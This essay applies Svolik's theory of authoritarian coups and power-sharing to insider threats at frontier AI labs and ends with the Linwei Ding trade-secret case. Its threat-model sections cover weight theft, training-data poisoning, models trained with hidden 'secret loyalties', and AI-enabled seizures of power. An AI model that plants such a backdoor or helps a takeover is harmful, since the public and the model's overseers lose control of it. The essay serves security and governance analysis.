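# Coup-proofing and insider threats at frontier AI labs: which of Svolik's mechanisms carry over

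## What is being compared, and who stands for the dictator and the guards?

Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost office by non-constitutional means. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of these (68 per cent) in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Coups are still the most common kind of exit when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year, whose hold on office may have been weak from the start.

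"Non-constitutional" covers any exit that did not follow a natural death, an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Svolik counts only these exits because they are the ones in which the leader most plausibly left against his will. He treats a forced removal by any insider as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so he includes both the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana by army officers in 1966 and Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), citing the book, put non-constitutional exits at about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the period.

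Rulers guard against this danger with what political scientists call coup-proofing, measures that make a coup by insiders less likely to be tried or to succeed. The companies that build the most capable AI systems face a broadly similar problem. They have to give some people access to very valuable models, and those people could use that access to steal or misuse the models. It is an open question how much of what is known about the dictator's problem applies to the company's. The 205 removals are of limited help in answering it, because they are a share of successful removals and don't measure a ruler's risk in a given year or the number of plots that failed. They do show that insiders carried out most of the successful removals.

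### The two problems of authoritarian rule

Svolik separates two conflicts. One, the control problem, is between those who rule and the population they exclude from power. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania lost power this way in December 1989, when a rally his own government had called turned against him, protests spread, and the army refused to go on using force. Svolik argues from his figures that this conflict is the smaller part of dictatorial politics, though earlier scholars had mostly focused on it.

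The larger part is the power-sharing problem, the conflict between a dictator and the allies he needs to rule. Few dictators control enough resources to govern alone, so most depend on a ruling coalition, the people who support the dictator and, with him, hold enough power for the regime to survive. Bashar al-Asad of Syria, for example, trained as an eye doctor and had no political career until his older brother died. When he became president in 2000, he relied on a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and party officials that his father had put together for him.

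A dictator wants more power at his allies' expense and has the opportunity to take it. According to Svolik, only their threat to replace him effectively deters him. Svolik calls an attempt to replace him an allies' rebellion, and in practice it is usually a coup. While the threat is credible, the regime is a contested autocracy. If the dictator gets away with enough small seizures of power, the threat stops being credible and he becomes an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer remove. Saddam Hussein lost power to a foreign occupier, Muammar Qaddafi to an uprising and Joseph Stalin to a stroke, none of them to his inner circle. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009), an earlier article, contains the formal model from which this argument comes.

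Svolik points to two conditions that set dictatorships apart and keep the two sides from simply agreeing on a division and sticking to it. No independent authority has the power to enforce agreements among the dictator, his allies and the agents who carry out repression, so a general whom the dictator has cheated of a promised post has no court to go to. And violence is always available as the final way to settle a dispute. Secrecy adds to the problem, but Svolik thinks institutions can help with it. A council that meets regularly under known rules lets the allies see whether the dictator is keeping to the bargain, which prevents some rebellions that would have started from a misunderstanding.

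Neither condition describes a company well. A company is subject to the courts, and its disputes do not normally end in violence. This is the most obvious reason to doubt the comparison. If Svolik's account of a mechanism relies on either condition, we need to show that the mechanism can work without it before applying it to a company.

### What an insider at a lab can do

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the best capability yet reached. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, quotes security researchers at the RAND Corporation who say labs should guard the weights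 with special care because they are the product of all the computing power, processed data and algorithmic work that went into training. In some cases, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to make.

Here, an insider is anyone with authorised access, from a contractor to the chief executive, which is slightly broader than the usual meaning. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the risk reports that companies must give regulators, describes insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access, who may act alone or with a foreign government or a criminal group. It distinguishes three harms an insider can do, and the differences matter for what follows.

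Theft, which security specialists call exfiltration, means copying the weights without authorisation and taking the copy out of the company. The developer then permanently loses control of that copy. The new holder can train away the safety measures and use the model for large-scale attacks or their own AI research.

In misuse, the insider leaves the weights in place and uses the company's own running model for a harmful purpose, such as carrying out a large cyberattack or developing a biological weapon. Insiders are better placed to do this than the public because labs keep versions of their models for testing and research that lack the usual safety filters. In principle, the company can stop misuse by cutting off access, provided somebody notices it.

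Tampering, which Delaney and colleagues discuss as sabotage, changes the model itself. An insider might poison the training data, corrupt the tests the company uses to judge a model, or alter the training code. Because labs now use models to help build later models, such a change can pass from one generation to the next, and it may be hard to detect. The most serious version is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group.

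All three harms are worse with models that the public has not yet seen. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is strong at cyberoffence, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. During such periods, only a company's own people have access to its most capable model, and there is little outside scrutiny.

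The likely harms also depend on a person's position. A chief executive has little reason to steal weights that the company already holds. Tampering and misuse are easier for a chief executive than for a junior engineer, because the executive can order work that the engineer would have to hide.

### Two ways to lay a regime over a lab

The most obvious comparison casts the company's leaders as the ruler and its engineers as the guards. A ruler arms soldiers to use against the population, but the soldiers can also use those arms against him. Svolik treats this as moral hazard in repression. Similarly, a lab must give engineers access to weights and training code to build models, and that access lets them take or damage what they are building. Under this staff-threat mapping, coup-proofing is plainly good, and the practical question is which of the dictator's methods a company can borrow.

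The analogy is imperfect in at least two ways. First, an engineer who copies the weights does not want the chief executive's job. The chief executive stays in office, and the company keeps its model but loses exclusive use of it. None of Svolik's 205 removals is a theft of this kind, so his count cannot be used to estimate how often engineers will steal. Second, a dictator depends on armed men to hold down a population, whereas a lab depends on engineers for their skill.

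The alternative, a leader-threat mapping, treats the company's leaders as the danger. They correspond to Svolik's opportunistic dictator because they can take more control than anyone agreed to give them. The engineers are the allies who might stop them by refusing to do the work, resigning together or telling a regulator. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to use AI to seize power over a state. On this mapping, a company that fully coup-proofs itself against its staff removes one of the checks on its leaders.

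Svolik's theory fits both mappings because the same power makes the dictator's allies both the main threat to him and the main restraint on him. A political scientist can explain why regimes fall without judging whether a given coup was good, but anyone using the theory to design a lab's security has to decide what the security is for. If the aim is to keep the models under the leaders' control, every limit on the engineers helps. If the aim is to protect the public from anyone inside the company, a limit on the engineers helps only where the leaders are more trustworthy than the engineers, or where someone else is watching the leaders.

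Suppose a lab cuts the number of people who can work directly on an unreleased model from several hundred to ten, and the chief executive picks the ten. Most security reviewers would approve this measure. It makes theft harder, because there are fewer possible thieves and the security team can watch each of them closely. But far fewer people would notice if the chief executive had the model trained with a secret loyalty, and those ten owe their position to the person they would have to report. In Svolik's terms, the lab has moved some way from contested towards established autocracy.

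In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, under the name Project Glasswing, because general release would have helped attackers. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a 2026 LessWrong post, asks whether this restriction is a safeguard or an instance of the danger, since the people restricting access are among those Forethought considers likely perpetrators. The question arises from their position, which is not evidence about their intentions. It applies to any lab that limits a powerful model to a few chosen users, even for excellent reasons.

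Some measures protect against both dangers. A two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action, restrains an engineer and a chief executive alike if the chief executive cannot waive it or choose a compliant second person. Forethought asks for information security that is "robust against senior executives" for this reason. But tightening security does not by itself make it robust against executives, and a company that uses only the mapping in which staff are the threat has no reason to seek that robustness.

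### Which ideas are Svolik's

Only part of the dictator's toolkit of paying the guards, dividing them and having them spy on one another comes from Svolik. His account centres on power-sharing and the rewards that give allies a reason to stay loyal. He asks how a dictator and his allies divide power, what makes the division hold, and what the allies can do when the dictator breaks it. He studies ruling councils and parties as ways of maintaining that bargain.

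Divide-and-rule comes mostly from authors other than Svolik. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier modelled it in a 2003 working paper on kleptocracy, in which a ruler survives a challenge by buying off the group whose support the challengers need. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a related problem, the trade-off between loyalty and competence when a dictator chooses advisers.

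The best-known source for the practical devices is Quinlivan's *Coup-proofing* (1999), a RAND researcher's study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. These regimes relied on special loyalties and created parallel militaries and internal security agencies, which they funded adequately. They also encouraged expertise in the regular army, contrary to the popular picture of a dictator who keeps his officers incompetent. Quinlivan found that devoting resources to guarding the regime reduced the state's military power. Later scholars, including Erica De Bruin in a 2020 book, study the parallel forces as "counterbalancing", the practice of setting up armed forces outside the regular military's command so that they can resist a coup. These mechanisms are not Svolik's own, though the bibliography of his 2012 book lists both Quinlivan's article and the divide-and-rule paper.

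The attribution affects how much evidence supports each idea. The 205 removals are good evidence that insiders are the chief danger to a dictator, but they are not evidence that a second army makes him safer, or that a lab would be safer with a second security team watching the first.

### What others have already compared

No published work appears to apply Svolik's account directly to the staff and leaders of an AI company. The term "coup-proofing" does appear in AI safety research, but with a different meaning. *Safety Cases* (2024), which covers how developers could justify the claim that a system is safe, uses it for arrangements in which AI systems keep one another in check. Some of the systems act as police, and are rewarded for convincing reports of misbehaviour and penalised for unfounded ones. The possible plotters are AI systems, whose goals developers can shape through training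 in a way that no employer can shape an engineer's.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, deal more directly with politics. They consider a government that lets AI agents run its computing infrastructure and may find that it can no longer stop a program it has lawfully ordered to stop. In an appendix, they cite Svolik on why rulers both need and fear the bodies that use force for them, and De Bruin on counterbalancing. They suggest that AI gives the state more capacity but makes it dependent on the agents and the firms that supply them. They are careful not to claim that AI agents are functionally equivalent to political actors, and the paper is not about lab employees.

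The closest existing work is on AI-enabled coups. Forethought's report on the subject cites Svolik's book twice, for the premise that even dictators rely on other people and must win the support of groups such as the military. Forethought then argues that advanced AI could end this reliance by replacing those people. The report does not examine whether Svolik's mechanisms, such as pay, monitoring and the threat of rebellion, would work inside a lab as they do inside a regime. Svolik's data contain no companies, so comparing a chief executive to a dictator, or an engineer to a palace guard, is an inference from his theory, and the evidence for it has to come from the labs.

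## How does Svolik explain why inner circles hold together or break?

An inner circle holds together while its members expect to do better under the present ruler than under a rival, and while the ruler expects to lose office if he cheats them. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Carles Boix and Svolik work out when both conditions hold. The formulas below come from the 2009 draft, in which members are unsure how much a rival is really offering them. The version published in 2013 models this uncertainty differently.

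### When an ally joins a rebellion

Boix and Svolik set the total political power in a country at 1. The ruler controls a share λ, and the rest belongs to notables, people such as regional bosses who matter locally but are individually too weak to matter nationally. To stay in office, a ruling group must control at least a share κ, which is more than half. Boix and Svolik study rulers whose λ is less than κ and who therefore need allies. They assume that such a ruler recruits only as many allies as he needs, so the allies' joint power is μ = κ − λ.

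Each ally receives a reward, b, for supporting the ruler, which may be money, government posts, favourable policies, or a party career to which the ally has already given years of service. A challenger offers the allies a different reward, θ, if they desert. An ally who stays loyal keeps b if the rebellion fails and gets nothing if it succeeds. An ally who joins the rebellion gets θ if it succeeds and θ − r if it fails, where r is the ruler's punishment for failed rebels. A failed rebel still receives θ because Boix and Svolik have in mind an ally who would rather be second in command of an opposition in exile than a neglected member of the regime.

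Whether the rebellion succeeds depends on how many allies join it. The notables outside the ruling coalition hold 1 − κ between them. A new coalition without the ruler also needs κ, so even with all of those outsiders it has to win over allies who hold a further 2κ − 1. As a fraction of the ruler's coalition, that is

ρ∗ = (2κ − 1)/(κ − λ)

With κ = 0.6 and λ = 0.3, for example, the ruler's allies hold 0.3 and the outsiders hold 0.4. To reach 0.6, the rebels need 0.2 in addition to the outsiders' share, which is two-thirds of the allies. A weaker ruler with λ = 0.2 has to recruit allies who hold 0.4, so the rebels need only half of them. Weak rulers are easier to overthrow in this model because they need more allies, and a smaller fraction of those allies has to rebel.

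If every ally knew exactly what the challenger was offering, the model could not predict what they would do. With b = 1 and r = 0.5, for example, each ally offered between 0 and 1.5 wants to rebel if enough others will and to stay loyal if they won't, so a united rebellion and united loyalty are both possible. Boix and Svolik remove this ambiguity by assuming that each ally hears about the offer privately, since plotters have to work in secret, and gets a slightly different impression of it. An ally rebels if this impression, called a signal, is above some cut-off s∗.

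To find the cut-off, consider an ally whose signal falls exactly on it. He doesn't know whether the others have heard something a little better or a little worse. Given the way the model spreads the signals around the true offer, he should regard every possible turnout, from no rebels to all of them, as equally likely. If the rebellion needs two-thirds of the allies, he therefore puts the chance of failure at two-thirds, and in general at ρ∗. Loyalty is worth ρ∗b to him, because he keeps b only if the rebellion fails. Joining is worth s∗ − ρ∗r. At the cut-off these are equal, which gives

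s∗ = ρ∗(r + b)

In the example, s∗ is 0.67 × 1.5 = 1.0 for the stronger ruler and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the weaker one. The weaker ruler's allies will desert him for a challenger who seems to offer only a little over three-quarters of what he gives them, because they fear ending up on the losing side.

Since the payment b and the punishment r enter the formula only as a sum, the ruler can substitute one for the other. Paying 0.5 and punishing with 1 deters an ally as well as paying 1 and punishing with 0.5. Boix and Svolik suggest that the choice may depend on which is cheaper, which may differ between military and civilian regimes or between economies at different stages of development. A company cannot imprison or kill a disloyal employee, so if the formula applied to a lab at all, the company would have to rely more on payment, or on a court to impose the punishment.

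### What a council adds

The argument so far assumes that the ruler keeps his promises. To see when he will, Boix and Svolik suppose that ruling produces benefits of 1 in good times, which occur with probability π, and nothing in a crisis. In good times the ruler owes his allies a total of μβ, where β is the reward he promised per unit of power. Only the ruler knows how large the benefits are, so he can withhold the rewards in good times by claiming there is a crisis, and his allies can't tell whether he is lying. The only way they can deter him from doing this is to consider the challenger's offer every time they receive nothing.

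In the example, μ = 0.3 and β = 1, so the ruler owes 0.3. When he pays nothing, b drops to zero and the cut-off for rebelling falls from 1.0 to 0.33. If the challenger's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, a rebellion now succeeds with probability φ = 0.83.

The 2009 draft swaps two values for the probability that the rebellion succeeds. The probability should be 1 when the cut-off lies below every offer the challenger could make, and 0 when it lies above every possible offer, but the draft gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The formula for cut-offs in between, which gives 0.83, is correct.

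The ruler now has to choose between keeping an extra 0.3 today and avoiding an 83 per cent chance of losing everything he would have received later. His choice depends on his patience, δ, which is the weight he gives to the next period compared with this one. He keeps his promise if

δ ≥ μβ/(μβ + φ(π − μβ))

With π = 0.8, this comes to about 0.42.

Now suppose the ruler and his allies set up a council that reviews revenue and spending, so that everybody can see whether a crisis is real. The condition becomes

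δ ≥ μβ/(μβ + πφ(1 − μβ))

which is about 0.39. The required patience falls because the allies no longer rebel when an honest ruler has nothing to pay them with. His future in office is worth more to him, so he has more to lose by cheating. Rulers with a δ between 0.39 and 0.42 will share power if there is a council and won't if there isn't.

That range is narrow, but in the same example the council has a much larger effect on how long an honest ruler lasts. Without a council, a crisis occurs with probability 0.2 in each period and leads to a successful rebellion with probability 0.83, so he has about a one-in-six chance of losing office each period despite having done nothing wrong. A council removes that risk, at least under Boix and Svolik's simplifying assumption that it reveals everything.

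A harsh penalty for rebels can leave the allies as a group worse off. If the penalty r rises from 0.5 to 1.5, even unpaid allies will rebel only half the time, and the patience required rises to 0.55 without a council and 0.52 with one. The ruler is safer, but his promises are less believable because his allies are less able to punish him for breaking them. Under the leader-threat mapping, this is a reason to worry about very severe penalties for employees who defy a lab's management.

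The benefit of a council depends less on conditions specific to dictatorship than the rest of the model does. It requires only that the leader knows something important that his colleagues don't, and that they act on their suspicions, both of which can be true in a company. The lab's equivalent would be a body whose members could see for themselves which models the leaders were training and why.

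Even perfect information doesn't help the allies if they can't act on it. When φ is zero, both formulas require a patience of 1, which means the ruler values the future as much as the present. No ruler in the model is that patient, so power-sharing fails with or without a council.

### How small seizures of power add up

In his 2009 model, Svolik explains why allies tolerate the small seizures of power that turn a contested autocracy into an established one. The allies see only imperfect signs of what the dictator is taking. A rebellion might fail or prove unwarranted, so they may let a small seizure pass. But each seizure leaves the dictator stronger, which makes the next one safer for him, and he cannot credibly promise to stop. Gehlbach and colleagues attribute the outcome to the combination of imperfect information about the dictator's actions and the inability to make binding commitments.

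The 2009 model has its own equations, but Boix and Svolik's formula is enough to show why seizures of the same size do different amounts of damage. In the table, κ stays at 0.6, b at 1 and r at 0.5, while the ruler takes another 5% of total power at each step.

| Ruler's own share (λ) | Allies' joint power (μ) | Fraction of allies who must rebel (ρ∗) | Offer at which an ally deserts (s∗) |
|---|---|---|---|
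| 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 57% | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 80% | 1.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 1.50 |

The first step raises the fraction of allies who must rebel by 7 percentage points and the last by 20. Resistance is therefore easiest at the beginning, when the ruler has given his allies the least reason to resist. Once λ passes 0.40, the allies can't reach 0.6 without him, even if all of them rebel. He still can't govern alone until λ reaches 0.6. Boix and Svolik exclude the range between 0.40 and 0.6 from their analysis, but it matches Svolik's description of established autocracy quite well, because the ruler still needs his allies and they have no way to remove him.

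Below that point, the model gives weaker support to the idea that a more powerful ruler is more likely to cheat. A stronger ruler has fewer allies to pay, so he gains less by not paying them. Boix and Svolik acknowledge in a footnote that the overall effect of the ruler's initial power is ambiguous. In the example without a council, raising λ from 0.30 to 0.40 lowers the patience required from 0.42 to 0.31 if the ruler's debts shrink along with his coalition. If he still owes the full 0.3, the patience required rises only to 0.44. It changes much more when the allies can no longer replace him at all.

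The models also appear to differ on what happens after power-sharing breaks down. Boix and Svolik expect frequent changes of leader, because unpaid allies stay only until a more attractive challenger appears. The 2009 article describes dictators whose allies eventually can no longer remove them. Both can be right if allies can still assemble a replacement coalition in some regimes but no longer can in others. This would also help explain why some dictators last a few months and others decades, one of the facts the 2009 article set out to explain.

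Researchers disagree about whether allies who are able to resist a dictator will do so. In Boix and Svolik's model, the allies all want the same thing and differ only in the information they have. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that real elites often have conflicting interests and can't agree on when or how to challenge a dictator, so widespread power-sharing may not restrain him. If so, the ruler could escape control well before λ reaches 0.40.

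The process may not be confined to dictatorships. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026), introducing a special issue of *Democratization*, argue that one executive can accumulate authority step by step in many kinds of regime, and that fixed labels such as "personalist autocracy" hide this. This makes it more plausible that something similar could happen in a company. A company is subject to courts and a board that might reverse a seizure of control, but they would first have to find out about it.

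### The Politburo, Mexico and China

Stalin's rise was gradual in the way the 2009 model suggests. In *And Then There Was One!*, his book's chapter on personal dictatorship, Svolik (2012) describes how Stalin, a fairly obscure revolutionary, defeated his rivals in the Soviet leadership and eventually brought its main institutions under his personal authority. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who finds only two kinds of supreme authority in Soviet history, oligarchy and dictatorship, and counts only Stalin's rule as dictatorship.

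Boix and Svolik trace this change in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee. From 1919 until the Purges of 1936 to 1938, its members took the main decisions together and generally followed the rules on membership, agenda and procedure. By the time of the Purges, Stalin had enough power to rule alone. He then made decisions with four to eight favourites, whom he added and dropped as he liked, at informal meetings that were often held late at night and left no records. The Politburo's formal rules hardly changed, so they gave no sign that the committee had stopped working.

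They then look for events that weakened Stalin's control for unrelated reasons. The Second World War gave his associates more independence, and he attacked several of them as soon as it was over. Between 1950 and 1952 his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow. The rest of the group met without him 39, 38 and 42 times in successive years, and set up committees with clear membership, responsibilities and agendas. These arrangements later became the basis for collective leadership after his death. The episode is good evidence for the theory because the regime and many of the people stayed the same while Stalin's control varied. But the need to run the government while he was away might have been enough to produce regular meetings.

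The revived Politburo gave its members some warning. In 1957 several of them came to suspect that Nikita Khrushchev's increasingly independent behaviour meant he was preparing to get rid of them, and they tried to remove him but failed. According to Boix and Svolik, participants on both sides weighed the strength of the two camps, how they would fare under each leader, and their wish to end up on the winning side. These are roughly the quantities in the formula for s∗.

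In a 2008 model by Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors, which Gehlbach and colleagues describe, a ruling group can hold together for a different reason. Its members can eliminate one another, and nobody can promise to stop. Three members with power of 3, 4 and 5 are safe together. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. If a member with power of 10 joins, the other three, who have 12 between them, will remove him and stop there. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this with the fate of Lavrentii Beria, the powerful Politburo member whom his colleagues eliminated after Stalin's death. While Stalin was alive, with a power of 20, the group of five was stable. The other three could not overthrow Stalin without Beria, who would not help because he would have been next. In this model, members stay together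 because they fear the next purge, and the ruler's rewards play no part.

In Mexico, an institution began to work after decades of failure. In the first four decades after independence in 1821, the country had more than 50 presidents, about one every nine months. Long periods of personal rule followed under Benito Juárez and Porfirio Díaz, and then a revolution and civil war. Generals were still fighting over the presidency in the 1920s. In 1923, half the army joined a revolt against President Álvaro Obregón's choice of Plutarco Elías Calles as his successor.

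After an assassin killed Obregón, no strongman could easily seize power in Mexico. Calles barred the top generals from running for president and brought the main political groups together in the National Revolutionary Party, which held its founding convention in March 1929. About a quarter of the army rebelled, but the government easily defeated what Boix and Svolik call the last insurrection in Mexican politics. By 1934 the party was choosing leaders and filling government posts under settled rules. Presidents still had great influence over who succeeded them, but each served only six years and could not build a permanent following strong enough to overturn the system.

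The generals were already fairly evenly matched when Calles founded the party. This fits Boix and Svolik's theory, in which an institution works only under such conditions, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of the stability came from the party and how much from the balance that made the party possible.

In China the balance depended partly on retired leaders. The World (2022), summarising research by Leber and colleagues on the leadership transitions after Mao Zedong, describes a power-sharing arrangement that lasted more than three decades. An old guard with long experience and networks of loyal subordinates could restrain the top leader, provided its members trusted one another enough to act together. After Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi Jinping in 2012. In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on the presidency.

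According to research summarised in The World, Xi consolidated power first and his anti-corruption purges were a consequence, although outside observers often treat the purges as the way he gained control. This fits the 2009 model, in which a dictator can move openly against his allies once they are unable to respond. It suggests that a visible purge is a late warning. In a lab, waiting for the purge might mean waiting until the chief executive dismisses the people responsible for safety, when the important change was an earlier, more mundane one in who could approve a training run.

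### Do institutions really prevent coups?

Boix and Svolik also test their argument statistically, using data on dictatorships from 1950 to 1999. They use legislatures as their example of an institution because dictators find them harder to manipulate than ruling councils or parties. Most dictatorships had such institutions. The proportion with a legislature fell below 60 per cent only in the mid-1970s, and from 1950 to 1990 between 80 and 90 per cent had at least one political party.

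The theory predicts fewer legislatures where the ruler is much stronger than his allies. Nobody can measure λ directly, so Boix and Svolik use substitutes. A ruler whose country exports a single product can often control it and pay subordinates from the proceeds, so he needs fewer allies. Superpower support during the Cold War could also reduce a ruler's need for allies. Their statistical model estimates separately how likely a dictatorship without a legislature is to create one in a given year and how likely one with a legislature is to keep it.

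With other factors at typical values, a dictator with a highly diversified economy has about a 1 in 8 chance of creating a legislature in a given year, compared with 1 in 28 for a dictator whose economy has one export. The end of the Cold War raised the annual probability from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent in single-export economies, and from 17 to 26 per cent in the most diversified ones.

These results support the theory, but Boix and Svolik find no statistically significant relationship between oil exports and legislatures, although an oilfield is close to their description of the ideal resource for a ruler who wants to do without allies. The end of the Cold War is also a rough measure of lost foreign support. It took that support away from many dictators, but it also discredited one-party rule and led donors to ask for elections.

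The second test is about leaders' survival in office, which averaged 8.47 years with a legislature and 6.06 years without one. Leaders without legislatures were about three times as likely to lose power in a coup or revolt. Countries with legislatures may differ in other ways, such as being richer, so Boix and Svolik control for these differences when they estimate the risk of each kind of exit. At typical values of the other factors, having a legislature cuts the risk of a coup to about an eighth, and the result holds under several assumptions about how risk changes over time. They also find a lower risk of revolts but advise caution because the data contain at most 26 revolts.

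An eightfold reduction is very large, and some of it may reflect which kinds of dictators have legislatures. In the same data, dictators who took power in a coup or civil war tended to abolish their legislatures, while those who came to power through an election tended to keep them. Boix and Svolik control for how leaders entered office when they study which legislatures survive, but their controls probably don't capture everything that makes a regime secure. Data on whether a legislature exists also can't show whether members used it to check what the ruler told them, just as the existence of the Politburo under Stalin doesn't show that its members could check what he told them.

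Timoneda, in *Institutions as Signals*, offers another explanation for the same pattern. On this account, a dictator who feels weak enlarges his coalition to reduce the plotters' relative power, then creates visible institutions to show how much support he has. This discourages potential plotters and makes those who go ahead more likely to fail. The institutions can protect him this way even if his allies learn nothing from them about what he is doing.

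Boix and Svolik's arithmetic supports Timoneda on this point if we drop their assumption that a ruler recruits the bare minimum of allies. Under that assumption, the weakest rulers have the largest coalitions, which appears to contradict Timoneda. But if the ruler with λ = 0.2 recruits allies who hold 0.6 instead of 0.4, fewer notables are left outside to join a rebellion, so the fraction of allies who must desert rises from a half to two-thirds. He has more people to pay, but he is safer. Both theories therefore predict fewer coups in regimes with institutions, and we can't use the survival results to decide between them. The difference matters for a lab because an oversight committee could restrain the chief executive if it informs its members, but could make the chief executive harder to challenge if it exists to reassure staff and the public.

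### Sharing power also strengthens potential rebels

The argument so far treats power-sharing as a way to make promises believable. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, objects that a ruler who gives rivals a ministry or a place in the army usually gives them the means to overthrow him as well as a share of the benefits. This problem is close to Svolik's moral hazard in repression, except that the threat comes from rivals instead of soldiers.

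Chad is one of Paine's examples. In 1979 a peace agreement divided the presidency, vice-presidency and defence ministry among the three main warring parties, which promised to merge their forces. Before they did, the defence minister used his own troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won. Across Africa, ethnic groups with positions in central government launch coups more often, and succeed more often, than groups without such positions. Many leaders therefore keep the defence ministry for themselves or give it only to members of their own party.

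Paine includes this effect in a model where a ruler bargains repeatedly with an opposition that is sometimes strong enough to revolt. The ruler can make temporary concessions, such as higher public-sector wages, which don't change the balance of power. He can also share power permanently, which guarantees the opposition a minimum income and improves its chances in any future revolt. A peaceful deal is possible only if the opposition can credibly threaten to revolt without one, the opposition would accept the best deal available, and the ruler prefers that deal to a fight.

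The last requirement can fail even when sharing power would prevent an immediate revolt. The opposition can't promise not to use its new strength later, so the ruler may choose to fight now, while he is in a stronger position. Paine's ruler cares about what he can expect to consume over his lifetime and will sometimes gamble his office for it, whereas political scientists often assume that rulers put survival in office first. Delay creates a separate danger, because an opposition that expects a favourable deal soon may accept temporary concessions and wait. This makes the ruler less certain that he has to share power today. In some cases each side acts unpredictably, with a real chance of a revolt that both wanted to avoid.

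There doesn't seem to be a published reply from Svolik or Boix, but Paine supplies part of one. When a ruler can go back on a deal by reshuffling ministers or closing parliament, the opposition's new strength may stop him. This is essentially Boix and Svolik's argument that a promise is only as credible as the threat behind it. In Paine's model, though, the opposition can also use that strength to attack him, and he won't agree to a deal that would make it too strong. Any amount of shared power large enough to protect the allies may be too large for the ruler to accept.

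The objection applies more to some arrangements than to others. In Boix and Svolik's account, the ruler's allies already hold power of their own, and a council only lets them see what the ruler is doing. Paine notes that a senior cabinet post brings its holder much closer to the centre of power than a seat in a legislature does. Legislatures are associated with fewer coups, but they are a fairly safe way to share power, so we can infer little from this about giving someone control of an army. By the same reasoning, a lab takes a much smaller risk by letting more employees see what its leaders are doing with a model than by giving those employees the ability to copy or retrain it.

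## What have insiders at AI companies taken or misused so far?

In the best-documented theft by an insider at an AI company, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI supercomputers. The trade secrets in his case did not include model weights, and no frontier lab has publicly confirmed that a staff member has stolen model weights. Most other cases are allegations that no court has tested.

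### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its data centres, which gave him access to confidential designs. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded the documents to a personal account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China while still employed by Google, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

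According to the 2024 indictment, Google did not discover Ding's main uploads until about nineteen months after the first of them. In early December 2023, it noticed that he had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. At the end of the month, Google learnt that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then reviewed his older activity and found the main uploads. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a US office to make him appear to be at work there.

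A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

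The US government's view of the case remained harsher than the judge's. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex reports that Ding is appealing the conviction (*Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

At the trial, Ding's lawyer argued that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). That description may have helped Ding, but it also raises doubts about Google's security at the time. A disorganised thief went unnoticed for more than a year, and Google caught him partly because he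 advertised his start-up in public.

### The state of the evidence on stolen weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

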